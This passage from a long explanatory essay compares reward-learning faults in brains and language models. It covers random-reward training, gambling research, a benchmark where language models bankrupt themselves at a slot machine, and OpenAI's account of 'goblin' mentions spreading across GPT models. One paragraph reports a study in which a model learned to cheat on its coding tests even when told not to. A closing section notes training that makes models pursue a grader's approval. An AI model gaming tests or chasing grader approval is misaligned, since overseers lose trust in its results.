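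Memorisation cannot explain all the improvements from random rewards. Chen and colleagues saw improvements in QwQ-32B and in a Llama model trained on a stronger model's answers, but not in a smaller Qwen model that had probably seen the test. They argue that strong models benefit because they give fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance. In their formula, the expected damage from random rewards in a group of 16 answers is 4 when 8 are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. But correct rewards would have supplied a push of exactly these amounts, so random rewards lose the whole push in both groups. The formula can explain why random rewards do less damage to strong models, but not why those models improve.

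Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, separated the effect of the model from the effect of the answers it trained on. They took two versions of OLMo-2, one from the end of its general training on web text and the other from soon after training on more specialised material began. Both versions then trained on identical answers with identical random rewards, 16 times for each set of answers. On answers written by the earlier version, the earlier version gained an average of 0.6 percentage points and the later version gained 4.5. On answers written by the later version, the earlier version gained 2.9 points and the later version gained 13.7. The problems were newly generated, so leaked test answers are unlikely to be the whole reason for the difference. It must lie partly in what each version had already learned.

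In the group that gained an average of 4.5 points, one run rose from 13.5 to 80 per cent. That run supplied 66.5 of the group's total gain of about 72 points, while the other 15 gained about 0.4 points on average. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are correct, but a researcher who picks the best run by its test score introduces that information. The variation between runs may also explain why Wu and colleagues found no reliable benefit on fresh problems.

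In a further experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. The score of a later version of OLMo-2 on real problems rose from 20.5 per cent to as much as 68.5 per cent when the prompt still contained instructions for solving a mathematics problem. Without the instructions, it never exceeded 23 per cent. The instructions seem to bring out a method the model has already learned, which some sequences of random rewards then strengthen.

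*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of training with unreliable rewards, says it is unresolved whether clipping, memorisation or model strength explains the improvement. In all three explanations, the improvement comes from something the model had before training. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* therefore recommends that researchers include meaningless rewards as a control whenever they test a new training method.

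### Comparison with false salience

Of the three readings of false salience, the one in which errors carry too much weight best fits the curious agent. Random pictures have low precision, so their errors should count for little, but the bonus rewards every error in full. Estimating the irreducible part of the error corrects this, much as restoring a proper sense of precision should help a patient. Yet the agent's forward model need not be wrong about the television. It may always predict the average picture correctly, and the agent will still keep watching because of the reward formula engineers chose. That fault is present from the start, whereas in Kapur's theory it develops in a brain whose sense of importance used to work.

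Random rewards resemble the noisy reading of psychosis, since they push up as often as down. If Shao and colleagues are right about clipping, the update turns that noise into a bias towards whatever the model already does most. In psychosis, by contrast, things that used to mean nothing become important. The rare run that improves enormously may be a better match if a few chance rewards set it off, because Kapur's mistimed dopamine bursts also attach importance to whatever happens to be present.

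In Kapur's account, a delusion begins when a person tries to explain their experience, and neither system does this. The curious agent's bonus for watching the television also fades once the pictures become predictable, whereas a delusion can outlast the false salience that prompted it.

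## Gambling in people and in language models

A slot machine, like the noisy television, stays unpredictable however long someone plays it, but its outcomes are wins and losses of money. Suppose each play costs 1, and the machine pays back 3 on 30 per cent of plays. The player nets +2 after a win and −1 after a loss, an average of −0.1 per play. Even someone who has learned this value exactly gets a prediction error δ of +2.1 at every win and −0.9 at every loss. These errors never shrink, but they average zero. A player who learns equally from positive and negative errors should therefore learn that playing has a slightly negative value, and stop.

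In 2013 the American Psychiatric Association moved gambling disorder into the same diagnostic category as drug addictions, although gambling involves no drug that could produce the dopamine surge in Redish's model. According to the review *Disordered gambling*, intravenous stimulants raise dopamine in a rat's nucleus accumbens at least fivefold, while food raises it by 37 per cent. The review also describes a brain-scanning study in which people who had practised a slot-machine game responded less to wins, and more to the spinning reels, than people who had not. Ordinary prediction errors change in the same way during learning. If gamblers overvalue the machine, the cause may be how they learn from ordinary errors.

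### Learning more from wins than from losses

One possibility is that wins change the learned value more than losses do. If the learning rate for gains is k times the rate for losses, V stops moving on average when

k × 0.3 × (2 − V) = 0.7 × (V + 1)

With k at 2, V settles at 0.5/1.3, or about +0.38. Staying away is worth 0, so the machine looks better once k exceeds 0.7/0.6 = 7/6, which means learning about 17 per cent faster from wins than from losses. The bias has to be stronger if the machine pays less. If a win paid back only 2, k would have to exceed 7/3.

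The resulting overvaluation is bounded, since V can never exceed 2, the value of a certain win. The error also has the opposite sign from the one Redish's drug produces. At V = 0.38 the average δ is about −0.48, so plays fall short of the player's expectation by nearly half a stake on average, but these negative errors are weighted too lightly to bring V down.

Suzuki, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Individuals with problem gambling and obsessive-compulsive disorder learn through distinct reinforcement mechanisms*, looked for this bias in 17 people with pathological gambling and 34 healthy people. Participants chose between two pictures, which gave a point or nothing on some trials and took away a point or nothing on others. When there were points to win, the gamblers learned faster than the controls from better-than-expected outcomes and more slowly from worse-than-expected ones. When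 there were only points to lose, the groups showed no clear difference. This weakens the explanation, because gamblers lose money they already have, rather than just failing to win more. Slow learning from worse-than-expected outcomes is also not specific to gambling, since 29 patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder showed it too.

A study of similar size did not find the bias. In *Computational modelling of reinforcement learning and functional neuroimaging of probabilistic reversal*, Zühlsdorff, Verdejo-Román and colleagues (2023) reanalysed the choices of 18 people with gambling disorder and 18 controls in a task where the better picture kept changing. Learning rates from reward and punishment were about the same in both groups. The feedback was smiling and sad faces, so the study could have missed a bias that applies only to money or points. Both studies were also small, so unequal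 learning remains a plausible but unestablished cause of compulsive gambling.

### Near misses and early wins

A near miss is a loss that looks almost like a win, such as two matching symbols with the third just out of line. In a 2009 experiment by Luke Clark and colleagues, people found near misses less pleasant than other losses, but near misses made them more eager to keep playing if they had picked the winning symbol themselves. Rats make a related mistake in a task described in *Nonhuman gamblers* (Paglieri, Addessi and colleagues, 2014). Three lights signal a win and two signal a loss, but rats tend to treat two lights as a win.

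Near misses need not mislead a learner that weighs all errors equally. Suppose the first two symbols match on 60 per cent of plays, and half of those plays go on to win, so that the machine still pays out 30 per cent of the time. The learner gives the matching pair a value of 0.5 and the machine its correct value of −0.1. With unequal learning, near misses make the overvaluation worse:

| Learning rate for gains ÷ rate for losses | Value of the machine without near misses | Value with near misses |
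|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| 7/6 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 1.06 |

Each matching pair adds a hopeful moment before the result, and the learner gives the hope too much weight relative to the letdown. This arithmetic shows only that the two effects could combine. People may also keep playing because they take a near miss as a sign that they are improving.

Early luck could also matter. *Disordered gambling* cites a study in which 26 per cent of people with gambling disorder reported a big win, averaging $620, the first time they gambled. Such memories may be unreliable. In a simple learner, the effect of the win would also fade quickly. With a learning rate of 0.1, a first win of 20 stakes raises V from 0 to 2, but about 29 ordinary plays bring it below zero. The value would last longer in a gambler who attributes losses to a different situation, as in Redish and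 colleagues' 2007 model. Clark connects this with gamblers' habit of explaining away their losses.

### Gambling caused by Parkinson's drugs

The most direct evidence that dopamine can cause compulsive gambling comes from Parkinson's disease, which destroys dopamine cells. Many patients take dopamine agonists, drugs that stimulate dopamine receptors, and some of them start to gamble compulsively. In 2010, Daniel Weintraub and colleagues reported on 3,090 patients in the United States and Canada. Five per cent had a gambling problem, and 13.6 per cent had at least one of four compulsions: gambling, shopping, sex or binge eating. Of the patients on an agonist, 17.1 per cent had at least one of these compulsions, compared with 6.9 per cent of the others. Doctors had chosen who received agonists, so the groups may have differed in other ways, but the gambling often stops when a doctor lowers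 the dose or withdraws the drug.

Learning studies suggest a mechanism. Michael Frank and colleagues (2004) taught Parkinson's patients which of several symbols usually won. Without their medication, patients were better at avoiding the worst symbol than at choosing the best one, and medication reversed this. Frank proposed that the drugs keep dopamine receptors stimulated during the dip in dopamine that normally follows a disappointment, so patients learn less from losses. In 2010, Valerie Voon and colleagues found that in patients with compulsive gambling or shopping, dopamine agonists increased both learning from gains and the striatum's response to prediction errors.

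These results fit unequal learning well, and they are close to evidence from a proper intervention, because changing the dopamine signal changes the behaviour. But agonists could equally increase the pull of gambling cues without changing what patients learn, as Robinson and Berridge's theory suggests. Most patients on agonists never develop a gambling problem, so the drug must also interact with some vulnerability that varies between patients.

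### Addiction from limited exploration

An agent may also settle on a bad choice without any bias in its prediction errors, because the consequences are too complicated to work out. Ognibene, Fiore and Gu (2019), in *Addiction beyond pharmacological effects*, simulated agents in a row of connected states. One end had a healthy reward of 1, after which the agent returned to the middle. The other end had a reward of 10, followed by a maze of 14 states in which actions had uncertain results, most steps carried a penalty of 1.2 and leaving carried a penalty of 4. Over time, the penalties made the large reward the worse choice.

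Each agent combined ordinary Q-learning with a planner that learned a map of the world. The planner could make only 50 value updates per step, but finding the best policy took about 5,000. Agents soon split into two groups, depending on where they happened to go in their first few explorations. After 1,000 steps, half of the agents with 50 updates preferred the addictive reward, and after 10,000 steps as many as 90 per cent did. With 500 updates, at most 20 per cent preferred it at first and none did at the end.

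More experience therefore made poor planners worse, because they kept returning to the large reward and learned little about the alternative. Agents that used Q-learning alone recovered, but most of the addicted ones took up to 200,000 steps, whereas healthy agents settled on the better choice in under 300. Spending time in a safe version of the world beforehand gave agents some protection. Moving the healthy reward made many agents that had been doing well switch to the addictive one. In all these cases the reward is sound, since the best policy avoids the addictive state. The agents fail because of how they explore and plan, as did those of Metoyer's agents that never learned the route to the goal.

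Gambling may suit this explanation because its harms, such as debt and damaged relationships, come later and by many routes. Ognibene and colleagues suggest that treatment should make those consequences simpler and more explicit, but their evidence comes only from simulations. In *Computational models of behavioral addictions*, Kato, Shimomura and colleagues (2022) cite a finding that gamblers deliberately explore uncertain options less than other people do, but they point out that nobody had tested these mechanisms in experiments designed to do so.

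Another model, by Kato and colleagues, comes closer to a non-compensable error. After years of a rewarding habit, a person's internal map may become so coarse and rigid that no setting of the values fits the rewarded state. The reward then always seems better than predicted, even without a drug.

### Six language models at the slot machine

Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, gave language models a slot machine with a 30 per cent chance of winning three times the stake. Each model started with $100 and could stop at any time, and stopping was the best move. The team call behaviour "addiction-like" if it resembles the clinical signs of pathological gambling, and do not claim that the models feel craving.

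In half of the games, every bet was $10, and in the rest the model chose bets of $5 to $100. Prompts could tell the model to set its own target or to maximise its reward, hint at a hidden pattern, or state the payout or the odds. Each model played 1,600 games with each kind of bet. With fixed bets, the six models went bankrupt in 0 to 3.1 per cent of games. With variable bets, the rate ranged from 5.4 per cent for Gemma-2-9B to 72.3 per cent for LLaMA-3.1-8B.

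Variable bets could be ten times larger than fixed ones, so the team ran a control with matched caps. A fixed-bet player always staked the maximum, and a variable-bet player could stake any amount up to it. Averaged over three models, variable bets still led to more bankruptcies at every cap, by 7 to 45 percentage points. Part of this gap arose because the two GPT models often refused to play when the fixed stake was high. At a $70 cap, Gemini-2.5-Flash played every game and went bankrupt 20 per cent of the time with fixed bets and 62 per cent with variable ones. The prompts in all these games included every added instruction. With the plain prompt, two of the three models never went bankrupt.

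The most striking result came from LLaMA-3.1-8B when the team added one freedom at a time:

| Betting rule | Bankrupt | Average stake | Bet again after first loss | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $70 every round | 2% | $67.80 | 18% | 1.0 |
| Model picks a stake once, up to $70 | 5% | $36.60 | 45% | 1.9 |
| Model picks each round, up to $70 | 85% | $30.90 | 100% | 15.9 |
| Model picks each round, up to $100 | 80% | $31.10 | 100% | 15.1 |

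The bankruptcy rate jumped when the model could revise its stake, even though its average stake fell. Lee and colleagues attribute this to loss chasing, which means betting more to win back losses, because a model that can revise its stake faces a new decision after each loss. But continuing to play is enough to explain most of the jump. A player who bets a fixed third of the starting money each round and never stops will go broke within 15 rounds in 69 per cent of games, so a high bankruptcy rate mainly shows that the model did not stop.

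Their measure of loss chasing has a similar weakness, which they acknowledge. After a single loss, variable-bet players raised the share of their money they staked by an average of 58 per cent. But someone who loses $20 out of $100 and stakes $20 again has raised that share by 25 per cent without betting a dollar more. The behaviour after wins is clearer evidence of escalation. A constant stake is a smaller share of the balance after a win, yet the share rose by an average of 28 per cent (with falls counted as zero).

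Goals had a separate effect in another task, where models could choose among three gambles with the same average loss but different spreads, or leave with their money. Telling them to set their own target roughly doubled the bankruptcy rate, from about 19 to 36 per cent, whereas telling them to maximise their reward had almost no effect. The increase was large in the four commercial models and small or absent in the two open-weight ones. Models with a target also chose the riskiest gamble more often. This is partly reasonable, because a player who must reach a target in a losing game has more use for a rare large win than for many small bets. More strangely, the models often raised the target while they played. Counting only targets that they stated outright, they did so in about 25 to 37 per cent of games with the goal instruction and almost never without it.

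### Explanations that need no weight updates

These models cannot have learned to gamble from prediction errors during the game, because their weights were fixed, as in any deployed model. Only the prompt changed between rounds, when a program inserted the current balance and the results of earlier rounds. LLaMA's 16 rounds of play therefore don't reproduce, even on a small scale, the learning that may build up over months in a human gambler.

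A model can still adapt to the text in front of it, which is called in-context learning. Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024) found in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters* that language models learn more in this way from better-than-expected outcomes than from worse-than-expected ones. The bias disappeared when the task did not imply that the model was making the choices. The bias resembles the unequal learning that Suzuki and colleagues found in gamblers, and it could make a losing machine look attractive. But it does not explain loss chasing, because even a learner that learns little from a loss should value the machine slightly less afterwards, which gives it no reason to bet more. In people, too, the urge to win the money back needs some further explanation, such as a goal of breaking even.

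Goals in the prompt probably account for much of the models' persistence. When Gemma made single decisions, the goal instruction cut the share of replies that stopped the game from 64 to 6 per cent. Across four models choosing their own stakes, the bankruptcy rate rose from 11.5 per cent with the plain prompt to 59 per cent with all five additions. Weak reasoning also contributes. Adding an explanation that the game loses money on average and that stopping at once is best cut the bankruptcy rate in variable-bet games from 32 to 2 per cent for Gemini and from 15 to 0 per cent for Gemma. LLaMA's rate fell from 82 per cent but was still 47 per cent.

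The models may also be imitating the gamblers in their training text, who chase losses and talk about hot streaks. Such imitation would produce the outward signs of a gambling disorder without its mechanism. Lee and colleagues tested for imitation by putting example games in the prompt. An example of escalating bets clearly increased bankruptcies in only one of six comparisons. This makes simple copying from the prompt unlikely, but the experiment did not test whether the models learned to imitate gamblers in training.

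### Reading and steering the bets

The team then used Gemma's and LLaMA's internal activity just before each decision to predict how aggressively they would bet. After allowing for the model's balance and the round number, the predictions explained 17 per cent of the variation in Gemma's slot-machine bets and 11 per cent in LLaMA's. Adding the activity pattern behind the predictions to the network did not change the bets.

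The team computed a different pattern by subtracting the average activity in cautious rounds from the average in rounds where the model bet boldly for its situation. Adding this pattern to six layers of the network raised the stakes more than adding random patterns of the same size did. Removing it lowered Gemma's average stake from 6.6 to 2.8 per cent of its balance, and LLaMA's from 21.1 to 15.9 per cent. The pattern therefore helps to set the size of the bet. But the team built it from the bets themselves, so it need not represent expected winnings, a prediction error or anything like craving. It also acts immediately and without learning, which makes it more like Zhang's multiplier κ on wanting than like δ.

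### Newer models

All six models are small or low-cost versions released between 2024 and mid-2025, several generations behind the strongest models of late 2026. Lee and colleagues leave larger models to future work. The nearest test of newer models is *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026), a football-betting simulation. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, each played through the 2023–24 English Premier League season five times. They could build statistical models from past results and had to place at least one bet, of as little as a penny, on every match day.

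The benchmark takes its name from the Kelly criterion, a formula for the share of one's money to stake so that it grows fastest in the long run:

share = (rp − (1 − p))/r

where p is the chance of winning and r is the net gain per unit staked. For Lee's slot machine, this gives (2 × 0.3 − 0.7)/2 = −0.05, which means that the right stake is nothing. In football, a bettor who estimates p better than the bookmaker can make money.

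All five models lost money on average, and 6 of the 25 runs ended in bankruptcy. Grady and colleagues trace the losses mainly to predictions worse than the bookmakers' odds. On average, GPT-5.4 lost 8 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 11 per cent. Neither went bankrupt in any run. In one run, GPT-5.4 concluded that it could not beat the market and cut its bets to pennies. In another, Claude Opus 4.6 staked a smaller share of its money after a series of losses, which is the opposite of loss chasing.

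The weaker models' largest losses did not always come from compulsion either. Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct Kelly function but never used it, because it kept formatting its commands wrongly. It ended one season by accidentally staking 98 per cent of its remaining money on a single match. KellyBench did not measure how stakes changed after losses across all the runs, and it did not let the models refuse to bet, so it cannot show whether newer models would refuse to bet on Lee's slot machine.

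## Mood swings, and a verbal habit that spread across GPT models

A gambler who learns faster from wins than from losses has a constant bias. Mood may add a bias that changes with recent experience. Good results make a person cheerful, and a cheerful person perceives the next result as better than it is, so it comes as another pleasant surprise. In 2015 the neuroscientists Eran Eldar and Yael Niv modeled this loop mathematically and showed that it can make mood and learned value swing up and down even when the reward stays the same. Language-model training can also contain a loop, because developers reuse a model's outputs as training data. A well-documented example is the habit of mentioning goblins that spread through several of OpenAI's GPT models in 2025 and 2026.

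### Mood as a running average of surprises

Eldar and Niv (2015), in *Interaction between emotional state and learning underlies mood instability*, kept ordinary prediction-error learning but let mood colour the reward. Mood, m, lies between −1 and 1:

perceived reward = r × f^m

δ = perceived reward − V

The constant f sets the strength of the bias. At f = 1, mood has no effect. Above 1, rewards seem larger in a good mood and smaller in a bad one. Below 1 the effect reverses, as when a dime means little to someone who has just won the lottery. Each prediction error then updates V in the usual way, at a learning rate of α. It also updates a running average of recent errors, h, which determines mood:

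h ← h + η(δ − h)

m = tanh(h)

The tanh function squeezes h into the range from −1 to 1.

Suppose f is 1.25 and a learner correctly expects a reward of 10. Unrelated good news then lifts m to 0.5. The next reward feels like 10 × 1.25^0.5 = 11.2, so δ is +1.2 and V starts to rise. V keeps rising until it matches the perceived reward, and then mood fades. The reward feels like 10 again, but the learner now expects more than 10 and is disappointed. If disappointment lowers m to −0.5, the same reward feels like 8.9, and V falls below 10.

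*Mood as Representation of Momentum* (Eldar, Rutledge and colleagues, 2016) argues that the bias is normally useful. If an animal finds unexpected fruit on several trees in a row, the season is probably good, and a good mood makes the animal raise its expectations of the other trees faster. The paper cites an experiment, repeated with 18,420 smartphone users, in which happiness depended on whether results were better than expected, not on total winnings. The theory also implies that gamblers who learn too little from losses should be in a low mood because results keep disappointing them, which is consistent with the fact that risk-taking and depression often occur together.

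### When the loop settles and when it swings

Eldar and Niv showed that the swings never die out if

f > e^((1 + α/η)/r)

With a reward of 10 and both rates at 0.1, the threshold is e^0.2, or about 1.22. The table shows how a small mood swing changes under these settings. A full cycle takes 60 to 70 trials.

| f | A reward of 10 in the best mood | In the worst mood | Size of the swing one cycle later |
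|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 11.0 | 9.1 | 3% of the original |
| 1.2 | 12.0 | 8.3 | 79% |
| 1.25 | 12.5 | 8.0 | 285% |

At an f of 1.25, the swings grow until mood nears its limits. V can't leave the range from 8 to 12.5, so the learner alternates between overvaluing and undervaluing by a limited amount. Eldar and Niv's example used an f of 1.2, just below the threshold, where swings last for hundreds of trials but eventually fade. At any f, the swings start only after a surprise, so a learner with a neutral mood and a correct expectation stays where it is.

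Slow learning makes the loop less stable. If V adapts ten times more slowly than mood, with α at 0.01, an f of 1.12 is enough to cause permanent swings. The threshold also depends on the size of r, which is a weakness of the model. If the experimenter counts the same $10 as 1,000 cents, the threshold drops to 1.002, though nobody's mood should depend on the unit. An estimate of f therefore means little outside the task it came from.

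### Evidence in people

Eldar and Niv tested one cycle of the loop. They had 56 people learn which of several slot machines paid 25 cents most often. Half of them then won $7 on a wheel of fortune and the rest lost $7, and everyone played two more games with new machines. At the end, participants chose between machines that had paid equally often in different games. Those who scored high on a questionnaire about unstable mood preferred machines they had played after the wheel spin if they had won, and machines from before it if they had lost. People with low scores showed no such bias.

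The draw did not change participants' estimates of how often each machine paid, so it probably changed how good the rewards seemed. Brain scans were consistent with this. Higher scores went with stronger striatal responses to later rewards among the winners, and with weaker ones among the losers. The choice effect appeared in two separate groups, of 30 and 26 people, but only just reached significance in each (p = 0.05).

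The experiment did not show mood swinging back and forth. The draw's effect on mood was no longer significant by the third game, whereas the episodes of mania and depression in bipolar disorder typically unfold over weeks or months. None of the analyses concerned patients.

Moningka and Mason (2024), in *Misperceiving Momentum*, applied the model to 21 people with bipolar disorder, none of them in a major episode, and 21 matched controls. Participants bet on a roulette wheel with known odds. Activity in the striatum followed the mood-related part of the model's prediction error in patients (p = 0.006) but not in controls (p = 0.22). However, the difference between the groups was not significant, even on what appears to be a one-sided test (p = 0.075). Moningka and Mason had also predicted that patients would show stronger coupling between the striatum and the anterior insula, a region that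 tracks mood, but they found weaker coupling. Because participants knew the odds, they had nothing to learn, so the study could not test whether inflated expectations lead to the next disappointment.

Other findings are consistent with the theory but add little support. According to *Treatment-resistant recurrent unipolar and bipolar depression*, prediction-error signals in the striatum are preserved in bipolar depression, while people with unipolar depression respond less to positive feedback. This would fit a working error signal that receives a biased reward, but it would also fit a signal with no bias. Lithium reduces both manic and depressive episodes, and *Neural signatures of risk-taking adaptions across health, bipolar disorder, and lithium treatment* notes that it also affects day-to-day changes in mood. A drug that lowered f should have these effects, but so should many drugs that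 act in other ways.

### Goblins in the GPT models

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company traced an odd verbal habit. After it released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had noticed it using the word "goblin" asked colleagues to check for it. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175 per cent and "gremlin" by 52 per cent. The words typically appeared in metaphors, such as "little goblin".

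The habit became much more obvious with GPT-5.4 and was concentrated in "Nerdy", a personality that ChatGPT users could select. Its system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) included an instruction to make "playful use of language". Nerdy produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of "goblin". Its rate of mentions per response was about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT.

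The prompt alone could have caused some of this, so OpenAI examined the rewards. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither word. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the outputs with these words higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets. OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but as training went on, use of the words increased by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. For example, if the rate with the prompt tripled from 10 to 30 mentions per thousand answers, the rate without it might have tripled from 0.1 to 0.3.

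OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the faulty reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had already begun training. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy option, yet it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did without the Nerdy personality. OpenAI then found many examples of "goblin" and "gremlin" in the data it had used for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. "Raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" had also become more common, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate. As a stopgap, OpenAI told GPT-5.5 in Codex not to mention creatures unless they were relevant to the user's question, an instruction quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*.

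### A bonus for all answers and a bonus for some

OpenAI's account does not name its training algorithm, but the group-relative advantage shows how a small scoring error can take over. Suppose a model writes eight equally good answers and each scores 1. A bonus for all eight would cancel. If the scorer adds 0.1 only to answers that mention a creature, the advantages are:

| Answers that mention a creature | Advantage of those answers | Advantage of the others |
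|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | – | 0 |
| 1 of 8 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 of 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 of 8 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | – |

The bonus stops affecting training only when all the answers mention a creature or none do. Its size makes no difference here, so a bonus of 0.001 gives the same advantages as one of 0.1.

The bonus has less effect when the answers differ in quality. If four answers are right and score 1, four are wrong and score 0, and one of the right ones gets the 0.1 bonus, its lead over the other right answers is only 0.19, compared with 3.02 when all eight were equally good. The bonus therefore matters most when the answers' scores are otherwise similar, as they may be when the differences are matters of style. The bonus also takes longer to spread a rare word. If one answer in a thousand mentions a goblin, fewer than 1 per cent of groups contain one, and the bonus has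 no effect in the other groups.

*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) showed experimentally that a model can pick up a judge's slight preference from its scores, without seeing any of its words. Small models wrote lists of invented syllables or numbers in groups of eight, and a judge model that favoured one animal scored them. In 17 of 46 usable set-ups, the model in training came to prefer its judge's animal, relative to a copy whose judge favoured a different one. The shifts were small. In one set-up, the relative likelihood of the two animals' names differed by about 7 per cent between the copies. In two of the set-ups, Kim and Choi removed only the part of the scores on which the judges differed, and the effect disappeared. OpenAI has not published a similar intervention for the goblins.

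### From one prompt to the others

The selective bonus explains the mentions of goblins under the Nerdy prompt but not those elsewhere. All of a model's answers come from the same weights, so a habit learned under one prompt is likely to spread to others to some extent, but how much depends on the prompt used in training. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, trained small models to mention goblins under various system prompts. When one model learned the habit under "You are a helpful assistant", it mentioned goblins in 56 per cent of answers under that prompt and 39 per cent under others. After training under a playful-mentor prompt, the habit was mostly confined to that prompt, where the rate was 62 percentage points higher than under others.

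Zhao and colleagues attribute this to a default persona that influences the model's behaviour under every prompt. In their account, the effects of training spread widely if it changes that default, but not if it takes place under a very different persona. The spread also depends on what the model learned earlier. Averaged over three prompts, the gap between the training prompt and the others was 63.5 points for models that had not seen goblins before, and 4.8 for models that had first learned the habit without a system prompt.

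These results suggest that a habit rewarded only in a playful persona might not have spread far by itself. But if OpenAI's general fine-tuning data already contained goblins, the habit could have spread much more easily from later Nerdy training. The comparison is imperfect because the small models learned by imitating examples, whereas OpenAI applied its reward through reinforcement learning. In a separate reinforcement learning experiment by Zhao and colleagues, a model trained under a programmer prompt learned to cheat on its coding tests half the time, and it cheated just as often under a prompt that forbade cheating.

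### Training on a model's own outputs

OpenAI proposes that a feedback loop strengthened the habit. The reward favours a playful style, and some of the playful answers mention goblins. The model then mentions goblins more often, developers put some of its answers into the fine-tuning data, and the next round of training makes the model even more likely to use the word.

Copying alone doesn't necessarily make a verbal habit more common. If one in a thousand of a model's answers mentions a goblin, and the next model reproduces those answers faithfully, it will mention goblins at the same rate. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, give the example of photographs of female health workers that look too similar to tell apart, two thirds of them labelled "nurse" and one third "doctor". If a model labels new photographs at random in those proportions, the ratio stays at two to one,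 but if it always picks the likelier label, it labels every woman a nurse and the next training set is more biased than the last.

They also proved that the total bias never exceeds δ(m + k)/m, where δ is the most bias each round of training can add, and m and k are the numbers of new examples each round collects from humans and from the model. Here δ is an error in proportions, unrelated to the prediction error. If each round adds at most 2 percentage points and collects one human example for every three from the model, the limit is 8 points. Without any human examples, there is no limit.

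Selection can make a rare verbal habit common within a few rounds of copying. Say one answer in a thousand mentions a goblin at first, and a reward doubles the odds of a mention before each round. The share then reaches about 3 per cent after five rounds and 51 per cent after ten.

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, found a similar difference between copying and selection. They gave models traits such as superstitious optimism or sycophancy, then trained them over repeated rounds on model outputs. When each new model started afresh and imitated its predecessor's answers, the trait usually persisted or faded. In a version using free-form documents, it grew substantially in only 12 of 270 runs. Traits grew reliably when the same model was trained over successive rounds to prefer its latest answers to those of the original model. Restarting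 from the original model each round mostly prevented this.

As these habits grew, the models' writing often became visibly worse. One model trained to be superstitious ended up writing little except lucky emojis. An occasional goblin does much less damage, so OpenAI could not rely on a collapse in quality to reveal the problem. Roe and colleagues' preference training also always favored the newer model, a preference real users may not share. But *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) cites other work in which retraining on synthetic data, combined with feedback from deployment, steadily amplified a bias in preferences.

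### How strong is OpenAI's case?

OpenAI has good evidence on one point, that the Nerdy reward favoured creature words. Such a reward should make those words more common under the Nerdy prompt. But OpenAI did not publish the number of datasets or the average size of the bonus, so the 76.2 per cent figure could reflect a large preference or a slight one.

The cause of the spread beyond Nerdy is less certain. The parallel rise with and without the Nerdy prompt fits transfer from Nerdy training, but another reward that gave playful metaphors high scores everywhere would produce the same pattern. Training a copy of the model without the Nerdy reward could have distinguished these explanations, but OpenAI reports no such run and says only that the evidence "suggests" transfer.

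The evidence is weakest for the role of copied outputs. GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data contained mentions of goblins, so the model had examples to imitate, but it could also have picked up the habit from its own reinforcement learning. How much of the increase came from imitation is therefore unknown, and OpenAI's fixes don't resolve this. Goblins became rarer in GPT-5.4 when OpenAI removed the Nerdy option, but that removed a prompt and didn't change the weights. For later models, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data together, so even if the goblins disappeared completely, it would be unclear which change had worked.

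The reward also does not explain why the model first used the word "goblin", because a bonus can only strengthen a word that the model already uses. The causes of other verbal habits are even less clear. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on words such as "delve" and finds few comparable measurements of the newest models. Preference training is a plausible but unproven cause of the habit of using such words.

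### Why mood reverses and the goblins did not

In Eldar and Niv's model, recent errors change how large the next reward seems. The value V eventually catches up with the inflated reward, and the disappointment that follows reverses the mood. OpenAI's loop has no such reversal. The extra reward for mentioning creatures did not depend on how training had been going, and the group-relative advantage keeps no lasting expectation that could later lead to disappointment. Goblins could therefore become steadily more common until every answer mentioned one or somebody intervened.

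Group-relative training would even cancel a mood-like bias, because mood in the model multiplies all rewards by the same factor, which would leave the advantages unchanged. *The pursuit of happiness* notes that some recent theories treat mood as an estimate of the advantage, so the two fields share a term, but their feedback loops still differ. A closer match would be a reward model that gave a style higher scores after each round in which that style had scored well. That could happen if developers kept retraining the reward model on preferences that its own earlier scores had shaped, but OpenAI does not describe any such retraining.

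The loops also respond differently to a repair. If a treatment set f to 1, ordinary prediction errors would move V 96 per cent of the way back to the true reward within about 30 trials. Removing the goblin bonus stops reinforcing the habit but doesn't reverse it. Answers with and without a creature then score the same, so the plainer ones gain no advantage, and the habit stays in the weights and in any data already collected from the model. Removing the habit requires penalising it, training on cleaner examples or starting training again.

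## Value signals and reward-seeking inside language models

Training taught the GPT models to mention goblins, but a verbal habit can spread without the model learning any estimate of how good the words are. A fault like the one in Redish's model of addiction needs a learned value (V) and a biased prediction error (δ) that keeps raising it. Researchers have found signals resembling V and δ inside language models, but have not shown that training changes the weights in response to them. Other experiments suggest that training can make a model pursue its grader's approval. In those experiments, the prediction error appears to be accurate and the reward flawed.

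### Neurons that predict success

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, which its layers revise one after another. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) call each position in that list a neuron. They looked for neurons that predict whether the model will solve a problem, so "value" here means the chance a half-written answer will end up correct.

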